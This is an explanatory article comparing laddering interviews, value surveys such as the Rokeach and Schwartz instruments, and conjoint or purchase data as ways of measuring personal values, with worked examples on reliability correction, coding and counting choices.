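# Do laddering interviews, value surveys and choices reveal the same values?

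## Three ways of finding out what a person values

Psychologists and market researchers define a value as a broad goal that a person holds across many situations, such as security, freedom or self-respect. An attitude, such as disliking a brand of beer, concerns one particular thing. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them by interviewing people about why something matters to them, asking them to rank or rate a list of values, or working backwards from their choices.

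If a researcher interviewed someone, gave them a survey and observed some of their choices, would all three methods reveal the same values? Anyone who relies on a single method assumes that they roughly would. This includes people who build machines to estimate what others value from their words, ratings or choices.

### Laddering

Laddering is a one-to-one interview that starts from a feature a person prefers and moves, through repeated "why" questions, up to a value. According to Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006), in *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*, Dennis Hinkle introduced the technique in a 1965 psychology dissertation. Hinkle was a student of George Kelly, who held that people make sense of the world through pairs of opposites and arrange those pairs in a hierarchy. Market researchers later adapted the technique to products. Reynolds and Gutman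 (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, illustrate it with one woman's answers in a study of salty snacks:

flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

Each step gives a reason for caring about the step before. The flavoured chip and its strong taste are attributes, or features of the product. Eating less, not getting fat and having a better figure are consequences, or results for the person who uses it. Self-esteem is the value, and the whole chain is a ladder. Many researchers also use the social psychologist Milton Rokeach's distinction between terminal and instrumental values. A terminal value is an end that someone wants for its own sake, as self-esteem seems to be here. An instrumental value is a way of behaving, such as being ambitious, that helps a person reach such an end.

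Before asking any "why", the interviewer needs a distinction that the respondent draws between products. The interviewer can show three brands and ask how two are alike and different from the third, or ask why the respondent prefers their favourite brand to their second favourite. Reynolds and Gutman also recommend tying the comparison to an occasion, such as a mother wanting to stop for lunch on the way home from shopping with small children. Respondents can usually come up with 10 to 12 distinctions for a type of product. The interviewer picks a few of these, asks which side of each the respondent prefers, and then starts asking "Why is that important to you?"

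Respondents often get stuck. In one of Reynolds and Gutman's sample interviews, about a bottled drink called a wine cooler, the respondent always buys the 12-ounce bottle and can give no reason except habit. The interviewer asks instead why the respondent doesn't buy the 16-ounce bottle. The respondent explains that it gets warm before they can finish it, so they pour the rest away, which wastes money from the family budget they are responsible for. The ladder ends at responsibility to family. Interviewers can also ask how friends might feel, or stay silent for a while. A full interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one.

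The wine-cooler interview also shows why someone might distrust the method. The respondent began with habit and finished with family duty. Reynolds and Gutman think respondents in this position discover a reason they had never put into words. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report a concern that repeated "why" questions instead push people to construct rational-sounding arguments for what they do. We can't tell from a single ladder which of these happened.

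The interviewer must also judge when to stop asking "why." *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a plan for laddering interviews with software professionals in which the interviewer counts an answer as a value when they notice that the "why" questions have reached an end. According to the plan, "goal" is sometimes a better word for such an answer.

### Value surveys

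In a value survey, the researcher lists the values beforehand. The Rokeach Value Survey (RVS) has two alphabetical lists of 18, one of terminal and one of instrumental values. Respondents rank the values in each list by importance "as guiding principles in YOUR life". The 1967 form came with gummed labels that respondents stuck in numbered boxes and could move if they changed their minds.

Blok, Brumback and colleagues (1969), in *An Analysis of Change in Student Values During Graduate Social Work Education*, gave this form to social work students at Michigan State University who had filled it in a year earlier for another study. Among the 31 students whose forms they could match, self-respect ranked second of the terminal values in 1968 and first in 1969, while pleasure stayed near the bottom. The form defines self-respect as "self-esteem", so the top of the snack-chip ladder exactly matches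 an item on Rokeach's list.

Ranking 18 values is hard. Kahle's List of Values (LOV) shortens the list to nine terminal values, leaving out societal ones such as a world at peace. The nine are self-respect, self-fulfilment, a sense of accomplishment, being well respected, fun and enjoyment, excitement, warm relationships with others, a sense of belonging, and security. Respondents commonly rank their top two and then rate all nine.

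The LOV has no explanatory phrases, and *Value-System Segmentation* (Kamakura and Novak, 1992) reports a case where that seems to matter. They sorted 1,331 American adults into four groups by their whole pattern of answers. Of the 218 people who put warm relationships first, 114 were in a group that also valued belonging and cared little for excitement, and 83 were in a group that wanted fun and excitement. Kamakura and Novak interpret this to mean that the first group had deep, lasting ties in mind and the second had good company or sex. A survey that recorded only the top choice would not have distinguished the two.

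The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the other two instruments. For the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents choose their most and least important values from a list and use those as anchors for rating the others. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read short descriptions of people and mark how much each person is like them, without being told that the questionnaire is about values. According to *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), rating an abstract word such as "equality" requires people to be conscious of their values and able to put them into words, while the portraits only require them to recognise their own values in somebody else.

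| Survey | Number of items | Example item | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVS | 36, in two lists of 18 | Self-respect (self-esteem) | Ranks each list from 1 to 18 |
| LOV | 9 | Being well respected | Usually ranks the top two, then rates all nine on a nine-point scale |
| SVS | 57 | Social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak) | Picks the most and least important, then rates the rest from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance") |
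| PVQ | 21, 40 or 57, depending on the version | "It is important to her to have a good time" | Rates likeness in six steps, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |

Both of Schwartz's instruments measure the same ten broad values, which his theory arranges in a circle. Starting from self-direction (independent thought and action), the order is universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation (novelty and challenge). Neighbouring values express similar motives, and a person can often pursue both in one action. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives the example of achievement and benevolence, since someone pursuing personal success is likely to have less to spare for people who need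 help. Schwartz reports finding this basic structure in samples from 67 nations.

Self-esteem fits less neatly into Schwartz's scheme than into Rokeach's list. Self-respect is not among the 46 items that Schwartz uses to score the ten values, and none of the ten is an obvious synonym. Kamakura and Novak, using an earlier version of the scheme, put it under self-direction, but that is a judgment others could dispute. Whether the woman with the chips appears consistent may therefore depend on which survey she fills in.

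### Conjoint analysis and real choices

In conjoint analysis, the researcher describes a product by a few attributes, gives each attribute two or more levels, and combines the levels into made-up products called profiles. Respondents see two or more profiles at a time and pick one, usually without any mention of values. In early studies, people rated whole profiles instead, but the field has shifted towards choices, as *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) recounts.

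The usual model treats the worth of a profile to the respondent, its utility, as a sum of separate amounts called part-worths, one for each level in the profile. *ConjointNet* (2025) has the general formula. With two attributes it comes down to:

utility = part-worth of the flavour + part-worth of the price

In an invented version of the chips example, bags are flavoured or plain and cost $2 or $3. Respondents pick the flavoured bag 88 times in 100 when the prices are the same, and the cheaper bag 73 times in 100 when the flavours are the same. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the analyst adds a random component to utility. In the logit model, which is very commonly used, the utility gap between two options equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking one over the other. Odds of 88 to 12 give a gap of about 2, and odds of 73 to 27 give a gap of about 1. Only differences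 in utility matter, so the analyst can set "plain" and "$3" to zero. Flavour then has a part-worth of about 2, and the lower price has a part-worth of about 1.

The more revealing task makes respondents trade flavour against price by choosing between a flavoured bag at $3 and a plain one at $2. The bags' utilities are 2 and 1, so the model predicts that about 73 respondents in 100 will pay the extra dollar for flavour. Analysts often calculate an attribute's "importance" by dividing the range of its part-worths by the sum of the ranges for all attributes. Here, flavour accounts for two-thirds of the total and price for one-third.

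That figure depends on the levels the researcher picked. If the prices had been $2 and $5, and each dollar still counted for 1, price would have had a range of 3 and an importance of 60%, with no change in what respondents care about.

Studies with more attributes have far too many possible profiles to show anyone, so each respondent sees only some. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) covers a design in which researchers draw the levels of each profile at random, which lets them estimate the effect of one attribute separately from the others.

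A revealed choice is one that a person makes in real life, such as buying a bag of chips or voting. Analysts can fit much the same models to purchases as to conjoint data. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) notes that the situation in a conjoint task is often hypothetical. In a hypothetical task, respondents lose no money by answering carelessly, whereas shoppers spend their own. But with purchases, the researcher doesn't control the options and may not know which ones the shopper noticed. If flavoured chips always cost more in the shops, purchases alone won't show whether someone buys plain chips because they prefer them or because they want to save money.

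Even a deliberate purchase can give the wrong idea of what a person likes. Reynolds and Gutman mention a snack-chip study in which some people ate chips other than their favourites and, when asked why, described strategies for limiting how much they snacked. Someone who avoids the best-tasting chips for that reason would look, in the sales data, like someone who doesn't much like them.

### The methods side by side

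A ladder is mostly in the respondent's own words, although the interviewer's prompts shape them and an analyst later sorts them into shared categories. Respondents can contribute less of the wording when an interview includes fixed answer options. In *LadderTeam* (2026), where a language model conducts laddering interviews about software designs, each session opens with a four-option multiple-choice question to clarify what a vague first reaction was about.

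Survey respondents get a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can report "better figure" on the RVS. In a conjoint task, the researcher supplies the attributes and the respondent supplies no words at all. Two people with the same part-worth for flavour might want it for opposite reasons, one because strong chips help her stop eating and the other because he enjoys eating a lot of them. Kamakura and Novak cite a hybrid of the two methods, a 1988 conjoint study by Kennedy, Best and Kahle whose attributes were three of the LOV values, each at three levels of intensity.

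The methods also differ in how much of life they cover. Laddering, conjoint tasks and purchases all begin with a particular kind of product, and a value appears in a ladder because the respondent connects it with that product. Rokeach's instructions concern the respondent's whole life. Schwartz deliberately leaves context out of his instruments because he defines basic values as holding across situations. He accepts, though, that someone's priorities at work or within the family may vary around their general ones. Researchers can reword the instructions to ask about a single setting, but they then measure something narrower.

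The methods also differ in whether they make a person give up one thing for another. A laddering respondent can reach self-esteem on one ladder and family on the next without saying which she would sacrifice for the other. A survey that asks her to rank values makes her put them in order, though she doesn't actually have to give anything up. Rating doesn't require an order, and some people rate nearly everything as highly important, which is why Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's average rating before comparing people. A conjoint respondent weighs flavour against hypothetical money and a shopper weighs it against real money, but both are trading off features of a product, and a researcher still has to work out which values lie behind their choices.

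The woman in the snack study could name self-esteem in her interview, place self-respect ninth on the RVS, and refuse to pay an extra dollar for flavoured chips without contradicting herself. Self-esteem may be her reason for liking those chips even though eight other values matter more to her, and the extra dollar may be too much to pay for flavoured chips.

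## What counts as agreement, and how much to expect

Suppose a researcher interviews 100 people about the snack chips they prefer, gives the same people a value survey, and wants to know whether the two methods agree. She could compare at least five things, and the methods may agree on one but not another.

### Five kinds of agreement

A researcher could check whether both methods turn up the same values. If a woman's ladder ends at self-esteem, the researcher looks for self-respect near the top of her survey. Such matches often happen by chance. If an interviewer picked two of Rokeach's 18 terminal values at random, at least one of them would be among the respondent's top five about 49% of the time. So if half the respondents have a match, that isn't yet evidence that the methods agree. Some values also fail to match only because the survey doesn't list them.

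She could also compare the order of values for the group. For the interviews, she counts how many people reached each value, and for the survey she averages the ratings. If security ranks above excitement in both, the methods agree on that part of the group order. A company that wants a single advertisement for everybody may need only this comparison. Different people can do the two tasks, as long as the two groups are similar.

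Differences between people are harder to reproduce. The survey and the interview agree in this sense if people who score higher than others on security in one also score higher in the other. To check this, the researcher takes one value at a time and calculates a correlation across people, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Psychologists often mean this kind of agreement when they speak of convergent validity, which is how closely the results of different methods agree when the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Anyone who wants to know what a particular person values, and not just what people value on average, needs this kind of agreement.

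Laddering also produces links between features and values, such as the link from a flavoured chip to self-esteem. Two methods could both show that self-esteem matters to chip buyers, but one might link it to flavour and body weight and the other to serving guests an expensive brand. The general value surveys don't mention products, so they can't be used to test these links. The association pattern technique is a better comparison because it is a questionnaire in which people tick the links they see between listed attributes, consequences and values.

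Lastly, the researcher could check whether both sets of scores predict something else, such as an opinion or a purchase, equally well. Two methods can pass this test without giving people similar scores. For example, scores from each method could correlate .4 with how much organic food people buy but not correlate with each other at all, if the methods measure different reasons for buying it.

### How a shared order can hide disagreement about individuals

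In the invented example below, four people rate security, self-respect and excitement in a survey, and an analyst scores their interviews on the same scale. The three values average 6, 5 and 3 under both methods.

| Person | Survey: security, self-respect, excitement | Interview: security, self-respect, excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 6, 4 | 7, 6, 4 |
| Ben | 7, 6, 4 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Carla | 5, 4, 2 | 7, 6, 4 |
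| Dan | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 2 |

The group order is the same in both methods. Each person's profile, meaning the pattern of scores across the three values, also correlates perfectly between the methods. Ben's interview scores are all two points lower than his survey scores, but they follow the same pattern.

Across people, however, the survey and interview scores are uncorrelated. On security, the four people deviate from the average by +1, +1, −1 and −1 in the survey, and by +1, −1, +1 and −1 in the interview. Multiplying each person's two deviations gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. The same is true of the other two values. Knowing that Ben's survey score for security is above average therefore doesn't help predict whether his interview score is too.

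The problem can arise when people have different priorities, not only when they differ in how high they score overall. These four people differ only in their overall level, so subtracting each person's own average, as Schwartz recommends for ratings, makes their profiles identical. But suppose everyone scores 5 on self-respect, and each person scores either 6.5 on security and 2.5 on excitement, or 5.5 on security and 3.5 on excitement. Everyone's scores add up to 14, so subtracting personal averages doesn't remove the differences. If Ben has the first pattern in the survey and the second in the interview, his two profiles still correlate at .99. With the four people arranged as before, the correlation across people is still zero for both security and excitement.

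Profile correlations are so high here because everyone puts security well above excitement. A researcher can check for this by correlating one person's survey with another person's interview. In the table, Ana's survey correlates perfectly with both Dan's interview and her own. Conjoint analysts who correlate attribute weights within each person should run the same check, since nearly everyone prefers a lower price.

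### Correcting for unreliable answers

Even two methods that measure exactly the same thing won't correlate perfectly, because people misread questions, hesitate between neighbouring answers and change their minds. Reliability is the degree to which one method gives the same result when someone repeats it or scores it again. In numerical terms, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with random error making up the rest. The standard correction is:

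corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of method A × reliability of method B)

Random errors in one method are unrelated to random errors in the other, so they spread out each set of scores without making the two sets rise and fall together. This lowers the correlation. If the reliabilities are .8 and .7, the highest correlation we can expect, even from two methods that measure the same thing, is the square root of their product, or about .75. Dividing an observed correlation of .6 by .75 gives a corrected correlation of .8.

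Two Dutch studies illustrate the correction. In *Measuring Values in Environmental Research*, Bouman, Steg and Kiers (2018) rewrote a short environmental survey, adapted from the SVS, in the style of the PVQ. For example, the SVS item "protecting the environment" became a portrait of someone who finds it important to protect the environment. Both versions cover four values: biospheric (concern for nature), altruistic (concern for other people), hedonic (pleasure and comfort) and egoistic (power, money and ambition).

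In the first study, 53 adults filled in both versions online. In the second, 155 secondary school students aged 14 to 18 did so on paper, with questions about climate change in between. Bouman and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha for every scale, an estimate of reliability that depends on the number of items and on how strongly they correlate with one another. The alphas run from .63 to .88. Putting them into the formula gives the corrected figures in this table:

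| Value | Adults, observed | Adults, corrected | Students, observed | Students, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biospheric | .79 | .90 | .78 | .89 |
| Altruistic | .66 | 1.01 | .67 | .97 |
| Hedonic | .71 | .91 | .66 | .89 |
| Egoistic | .77 | 1.06 | .65 | .94 |

The two versions appear to measure nearly the same values, and unreliable answers appear to account for most of the gap between the observed correlations and 1. Both conclusions are less certain because two of the corrected correlations are higher than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

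Sampling error is one possible reason. With only 53 adults, the 95% confidence interval for the observed altruistic correlation runs from about .47 to .79. After correction, the interval becomes .72 to 1.20, even if we treat the alphas as exact.

Another likely reason is that the two versions share their items. Among the adults, answers to the "ambitious" item correlated .86 between the versions, but only .37 and .45 with the rest of the egoistic scale within each version. Whatever is specific to the ambition item counts as error in alpha, but it appears in both versions and so raises the observed correlation. This violates the formula's assumption that the errors in the two methods are unrelated.

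The corrected correlation will also be too high whenever something irrelevant affects both methods, such as a respondent's wish to look generous or an unusually good mood on the day she does both tasks. A researcher may not notice the error if the correlation stays below 1.

The correction can also be too small, because alpha comes from a single sitting and misses any changes in people's answers from one week to the next. A researcher who runs the interview in March and the survey in May needs to know how closely each method's results match when the same people repeat it after a similar gap.

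Even a sound correction for measurement error describes how closely two methods would agree if neither had any error. Someone who has to act on one interview with one person still has to deal with that error, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for them.

The Dutch results also show that two measures can agree more easily about a group than about the individuals in it. In both samples, both versions ranked hedonic values first, followed by altruistic, biospheric and egoistic values, but individuals' scores on the two versions correlated at .65 to .79. Both versions also predicted opinions about equally well. Students' biospheric scores correlated at .70 (SVS version) and .62 (PVQ version) with how much they wanted the government to invest in the environment.

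Single items agreed less well than whole scales. Among the adults, the correlation between an item and its rewritten version ranged from .31 for being influential to .86 for ambition. This matters when comparing interviews with surveys, because a value in an interview may come from the end of just one ladder, whereas a survey scale averages several answers.

The scale correlations are probably close to the highest one can expect from two value measures, because the researchers wrote one version from the other, item by item, and people filled in both at one sitting. *Extending the cross cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* reports convergent and discriminant validity for the ten values in the full SVS and PVQ, whose items match less closely, among 200 Israeli students. Discriminant validity means that measures of different values don't correlate as strongly as measures of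 the same value.

### Rating, ranking and choosing

The Dutch surveys both asked for ratings. Other researchers have kept the values the same and changed the task.

Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, compared SVS ratings with best-worst scaling. In the best-worst task, respondents saw small sets of Schwartz's ten values, each represented by three items, and picked the most and least important value in each set. A value's score for each respondent is the number of times they picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times they saw it. The researchers randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to one of the two tasks; 202 completed the SVS and 404 made best-worst choices.

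Both groups put benevolence first and stimulation, tradition and power last, in that order. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages works out at about .96. The main differences were in the middle, where universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all had an average rating of 4.36, but the choices separated most of them. But nobody did both tasks, so these data can't show whether ratings and choices would identify the same people as especially benevolent.

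Lee and colleagues also summarise earlier research, in which rankings and ratings usually put the values in a similar order for the group but gave different correlations among them. Part of the difference in correlations arises because ranks always add up to the same total, so a person who moves one value up has to move another down. If people's ranks for five values all vary equally, the correlations between pairs of values must average −.25. Ratings have no such limit, and people who rate nearly everything highly push the correlations up. A researcher who compared only these correlations would find disagreement even if people's priorities were the same in both tasks.

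This affects how well each method reproduces Schwartz's circle. In the Australian data, the order of the values around the circle correlated .99 with the theoretical order for best-worst choices, but only .73 for uncorrected ratings. *On the relative importance of personal values* reports closer results in samples from Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel. Respondents compared values in pairs on a computer and also filled in the PVQ, and both sets of results supported Schwartz's structure.

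Testing whether ranking and choosing agree about individuals requires the same people to do both. *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) uses such data from a panel of American adults. In October 2006, the panel members saw freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order in every set of three, and picked the most and least important value in each set. This gave three comparisons of every pair. Jacoby counted one value as beating another if it won at least two of their three comparisons, and scored each value by how many of the other four it beat. After the November election, respondents ranked the same five values directly.

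Jacoby correlated choice scores with ranks separately for each of the 652 people who completed the ranking. The median correlation was .70. The correlation was .90 or higher for 29% of people and negative for 12%, including six people whose two orders were nearly reversed.

These are profile correlations, so they may be higher partly because many people ranked the values in a similar order. Freedom was the favourite, and 43% of those who completed the first task chose it over all four other values. Jacoby also tested agreement across people, by using each person's choice scores to predict where that person ranked a value. The choices explained 53% of the variation in the ranking of morality but only 20% for social order, which correspond to correlations of about .73 and .45. Jacoby used the scores of four values together for each prediction, so the correlation between a value's own choice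 score and its rank can't be higher than these figures.

The wording probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since respondents saw the same definitions of the five values both times. Some people may have changed their minds around the election. People whose political ideology moved more between the two waves did have less consistent values, but the correlation was very weak (−.12). Jacoby thinks measurement error is the more likely explanation for the negative correlations.

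The choices support this. People compared each of the ten pairs three times, and nobody chose the same way all three times for every pair. About 30% of people made choices that didn't fit any complete ranking, such as preferring freedom to equality and equality to morality, but morality to freedom. A 2005 internet survey with a similar task found this in only about 12% of people, so the amount of error can differ a lot between samples even with similar methods.

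A random ordering of five values correlates negatively with any fixed order a little less than half the time. Careless or arbitrary answers alone would therefore produce 12% negative correlations if about a quarter of the respondents answered one of the tasks more or less at random. This is a rough estimate, and the real share could be lower, since people with weak preferences will also reverse themselves sometimes.

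Jacoby's data also show that two measures can predict an outcome about equally well but link it to somewhat different values. The choices explained 33% of the variation in how liberal or conservative people said they were, and the rankings explained 36%. But valuing equality had a statistically significant link with being more liberal only in the choice data, and valuing freedom had one with being more conservative only in the rankings. The choices explained less of the variation in party identification than the rankings did (23% versus 35%).

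### Surveys with different lists

Two surveys may also disagree because they don't offer the same values. This should be a relatively small problem for the LOV and the RVS, because the LOV is a shortened list of terminal values. Beatty, Kahle and colleagues (1985), in *Alternative measurement approaches to consumer values*, concluded that both have convergent and discriminant validity for consumer research. They also found that people answered both surveys partly to make themselves look good. This matters for the correction formula because a shared wish to look good can raise the correlation between two surveys without making either more accurate.

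Researchers use the term "convergent validity" for correlations of quite different sizes, so a finding of convergent validity doesn't give an interviewer a specific correlation to aim for. Researchers can also find convergent validity between two surveys and still prefer one of them. Beatty and colleagues suggested that the LOV may suit some research better because it is easier to administer and picks up more of the values' influence on daily life.

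Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists differ more. In *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (2022), De Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues gave the RVS and the 21-item PVQ to 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. To make the answers comparable, they had students rate Rokeach's values on a six-point scale instead of ranking them. They left out "salvation" because they thought students without a Protestant background might struggle to relate to it.

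They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to score high or low together. The PVQ items formed six groups, Rokeach's terminal values another six, and his instrumental values three. A second analysis combined these 15 groups into five broader ones. Three of the five drew on both surveys, one only on Schwartz's items, and one only on Rokeach's. In one of the three mixed groups, Rokeach's items on family and national security ended up with Schwartz's tradition, conformity and security.

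De Wet and colleagues conclude that the 21-item PVQ comes close to covering Rokeach's values but misses six: self-respect, wisdom, and being broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous. They expect Schwartz's longer questionnaires to do better. If they are right about self-respect, the 21-item PVQ has no good match for the snack-chip woman's self-esteem.

There is some reason to doubt that all six are missing. The PVQ describes one person who likes thinking up new ideas, another who makes her own decisions, and another who listens to people different from herself. These sound a lot like being imaginative, independent and broadminded. Rokeach's items may have grouped together regardless of content because of how students answered his form, for example by giving high ratings throughout. The researchers also analysed the three countries together, so some of the groups may partly reflect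 differences between countries. A factor analysis of this kind is evidence about whether the two lists cover the same values, but it doesn't give a correlation between, say, Rokeach's "pleasure" and Schwartz's hedonism across the same students.

### What to expect from an interview

The survey comparisons give a rough upper limit for laddering. When the same people rated nearly identical items twice in one sitting, the scales correlated between .65 and .79. When people first chose between five values and then ranked them some weeks later, the correlations across people were at most about .45 to .73, depending on the value. A laddering interview differs from a survey in its wording, its task and its list of possible answers, and it starts from a particular product, so its scores are unlikely to match a survey's as closely as two surveys match each other.

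A low correlation between interview and survey scores doesn't have to mean that the two methods found different values. If interview scores had a reliability of .5 and survey scores a reliability of .75, the expected correlation would be only about .61 even if both methods measured exactly the same thing. Correcting for unreliability would then raise an observed correlation of .4 to about .65, which is moderate agreement. If both reliabilities were .9, the same correction would raise it only to .44, and the methods would be measuring rather different things.

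## Turning ladders into scores that can be compared with a survey

A survey answer is a number, but a ladder is a string of phrases such as "don't get fat" and "better figure". Researchers have to make several decisions before they can correlate ladders with survey answers. Those decisions can change which values rank highest, and some can make an interview agree with a survey for reasons unrelated to the respondent.

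### From words to codes

People express similar ideas in different words, so an analyst groups their phrases under shared labels, called codes. In the wine-cooler study, Reynolds and Gutman put "personal status" and "how others view me" under "sophisticated image".

Codes can be broad or narrow. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, asked 51 American students why they might want to lose weight and sorted their 342 answers into 12 codes. Leduc, Billaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Farmers' perceived values in conventional and organic farming*, started with 105 codes for 38 conventional farmers in France, Ireland and Sweden, and 109 for 40 organic farmers. Narrow codes keep more of what people meant, but fewer people share each one, so the count for each code is smaller.

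Some ways of merging codes also lose the direction of a preference. For *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) interviewed banana farmers in Uganda. Some preferred traditional varieties for their taste, while others preferred improved varieties for their big bunches. After merging both preferences into "cultivar type", they could see that the type mattered for disease resistance, but no longer which type people wanted for which purpose. A survey score measures how much someone wants a thing, so a merged code such as "risk", which covers both people who seek it and people who avoid it, couldn't match either security or excitement.

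Researchers usually check their codes by having two or more people code the same answers. Pieters and colleagues report 86% agreement, and Leduc and colleagues 73% to 75%. These percentages can't be used as the reliabilities in the correction formula, because two coders can agree perfectly about an answer that the person wouldn't repeat in a second interview.

### When the codes come from the survey

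Using Schwartz's values as codes for interviews makes them easy to compare with his survey, but some of the agreement will then come from the coding itself.

For *How personal and social-focused values shape the purchase intention for organic food*, Winterstein, Zhu and Habisch (2023) held laddering interviews with 31 Germans and 30 Thais who buy organic food. They coded the answers, using codes from earlier studies where they could, and counted how often each value came up. They then matched each country's five most common values to values in a later version of Schwartz's theory, which divides the original ten into 19. A dash in the table means the value wasn't in that country's top five.

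| Value in the interviews | Mentions, Germany | Mentions, Thailand | Assigned Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health of environment | 19 | – | Universalism (nature) |
| Social responsibility | 17 | – | Universalism (concern) |
| Quality of personal life | 12 | 33 | Hedonism |
| Personal well-being | 11 | 26 | Security (personal) |
| Long life | 7 | – | Hedonism |
| Self-fulfilment | – | 16 | Achievement |
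| Responsibility for family | – | 11 | Benevolence (caring) |
| Secure future | – | 10 | Security (personal) |

Winterstein and colleagues conclude that the Thais had mostly personal reasons for buying organic food and the Germans had more social ones. Nobody filled in a Schwartz survey, so the study can't show whether the two methods agree, but it does show how much the results can depend on the assignments.

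The table assigns "long life" to hedonism, which Schwartz defines as pleasure and sensuous gratification. Personal security seems at least as good a match, because the interviewees connected long life with things like avoiding illness and having a strong immune system. In Germany, hedonism has 19 mentions and personal security has 11. If we move "long life" to personal security, hedonism has 12 and personal security has 18.

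The contrast between the countries is more robust. Winterstein and colleagues classify responsibility for family as a social value in their table but as a personal one in their discussion. Under either classification, social values make up 36 of the 66 German mentions above and at most 11 of the 96 Thai ones.

Suppose the same people had also taken Schwartz's survey. Because every interview answer gets a Schwartz label, the two methods would always find values from the same list, even if people had talked about something that isn't on it. The snack-chip woman's self-esteem might be labeled achievement or self-direction, and nobody would notice that the survey had no close match for it.

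Borrowed codes don't automatically raise the correlation across people, though. If coders know nothing about a respondent's survey answers, their mistakes will be unrelated to those answers and will tend to lower the correlation. But coders who know the answers can inflate it. Suppose 100 people all give "long life" as their final answer, and half of them rate security above hedonism in the survey while the other half do the opposite. A coder who files every answer under security will match the survey for 50 people, but one who checks each person's survey before deciding can match all 100 using the same interviews.

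Winterstein and colleagues kept one of their two coders blind to the data collection, and the coders agreed about 85% of the time. But a coder who took no part in the interviews may still know which country an answer came from and what Germans supposedly care about. In a comparison with a survey, coders would need to be blind to the survey scores and preferably to the country.

Leduc and colleagues borrowed less from Rokeach, using his framework to divide the farmers' values into four classes: instrumental values concerned with morality or competence, and terminal values focused on oneself or on society. Within each class, they built codes from what the farmers said, such as "earn a living" and "think about future generations", neither of which is on Rokeach's list. Results from interviews coded this way could still differ from RVS results on particular values, but they couldn't provide independent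 evidence for Rokeach's distinction between instrumental and terminal values, because the coders had to use it.

It would be fairer for one team to build codes from the answers without using a list of values. Other people, who also haven't seen the survey results, would then match each code to a survey value or choose "none of these". The researcher could then report how many ladders ended in something the survey doesn't cover, which codes borrowed from a list of values would have hidden. She could also score ambiguous codes such as "long life" both ways and check whether the correlation changes.

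This wouldn't remove every influence, because values researchers tend to know the standard lists, and an interviewer can introduce a category before coding starts. In Winterstein and colleagues' interview guide, for example, the interviewer asks about the respondent's lifestyle, activities and "value system" to reach a conclusion about their values.

### Counting mentions or counting people

Once the answers are coded, a researcher can count either how many times each value came up or how many people brought it up. If Ana reaches security on four ladders, while Ben, Carla and Dan each reach belonging on one, security has more mentions (four to three), but more people mentioned belonging (three to one). The Thai figures in the table above must be counts of mentions, since the figure for "quality of personal life" is 33 and there were only 30 interviewees.

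Kilwinger and van Dam tested how much this choice matters. They asked 31 farmers to compare nine sources of banana plants, including a laboratory, a nursery and a neighbour, and then to explain their preferences. Each farmer produced 16 ladders on average, and the researchers used 88 codes for the answers, 25 of them for values. The ladders contained 420 different direct links, meaning pairs of codes in which one answer came straight after the other. For 60% of these links, only one farmer made the connection.

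Researchers usually summarise links like these in a diagram called a hierarchical value map and leave out any link that falls below a cut-off. Kilwinger and van Dam drew one map of the links with at least six mentions and another of the links that at least four farmers made. They chose these cut-offs so that the two maps would have about the same number of links.

| | Counting mentions | Counting people |
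|---|---|---|
| Links on the map | 53 of 420 (13%) | 51 of 420 (12%) |
| Attributes on the map | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Values on the map | 15 of 25 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

At least nine of the values on the first map are therefore missing from the second, because one person's ladders often start in different places and then come together. If a farmer says that three features of a nursery would each raise her income, and that income gives her security, she alone accounts for three mentions of the link from income to security. Such repetition happens mostly near the top of ladders, where the values are.

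A value can also be missing from a map even though many people mentioned it, because the cut-off applies to links. If five farmers each reached security by a different route, none of the five links would meet the cut-off. A researcher who wants to compare interviews with a survey should therefore go back to the ladders and count who reached each value.

According to Kilwinger and van Dam, most papers don't say how they counted links, even when they name the software. The program LadderMap counts each person once per link, they report, while LadderUX counts every mention. Leduc and colleagues used LadderUX, with a cut-off of 2, to map the ladders of five conventional farmers in France. If LadderUX works as Kilwinger and van Dam describe, some links on that map could come from a single farmer who mentioned them more than once.

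To compare how a group ranks values in interviews and in a survey, counting the people who mention each value seems better than counting mentions, because a survey average also gives each respondent equal weight. Kilwinger and van Dam recommend counting mentions, but for research into why people value a product.

To compare individuals, the researcher needs a score for each person. Raw counts of mentions tend to be higher for talkative people, since someone with 16 ladders has far more chances to reach security than someone with two. Dividing by the person's number of ladders solves this problem, but the score is very coarse when there are only two or three ladders.

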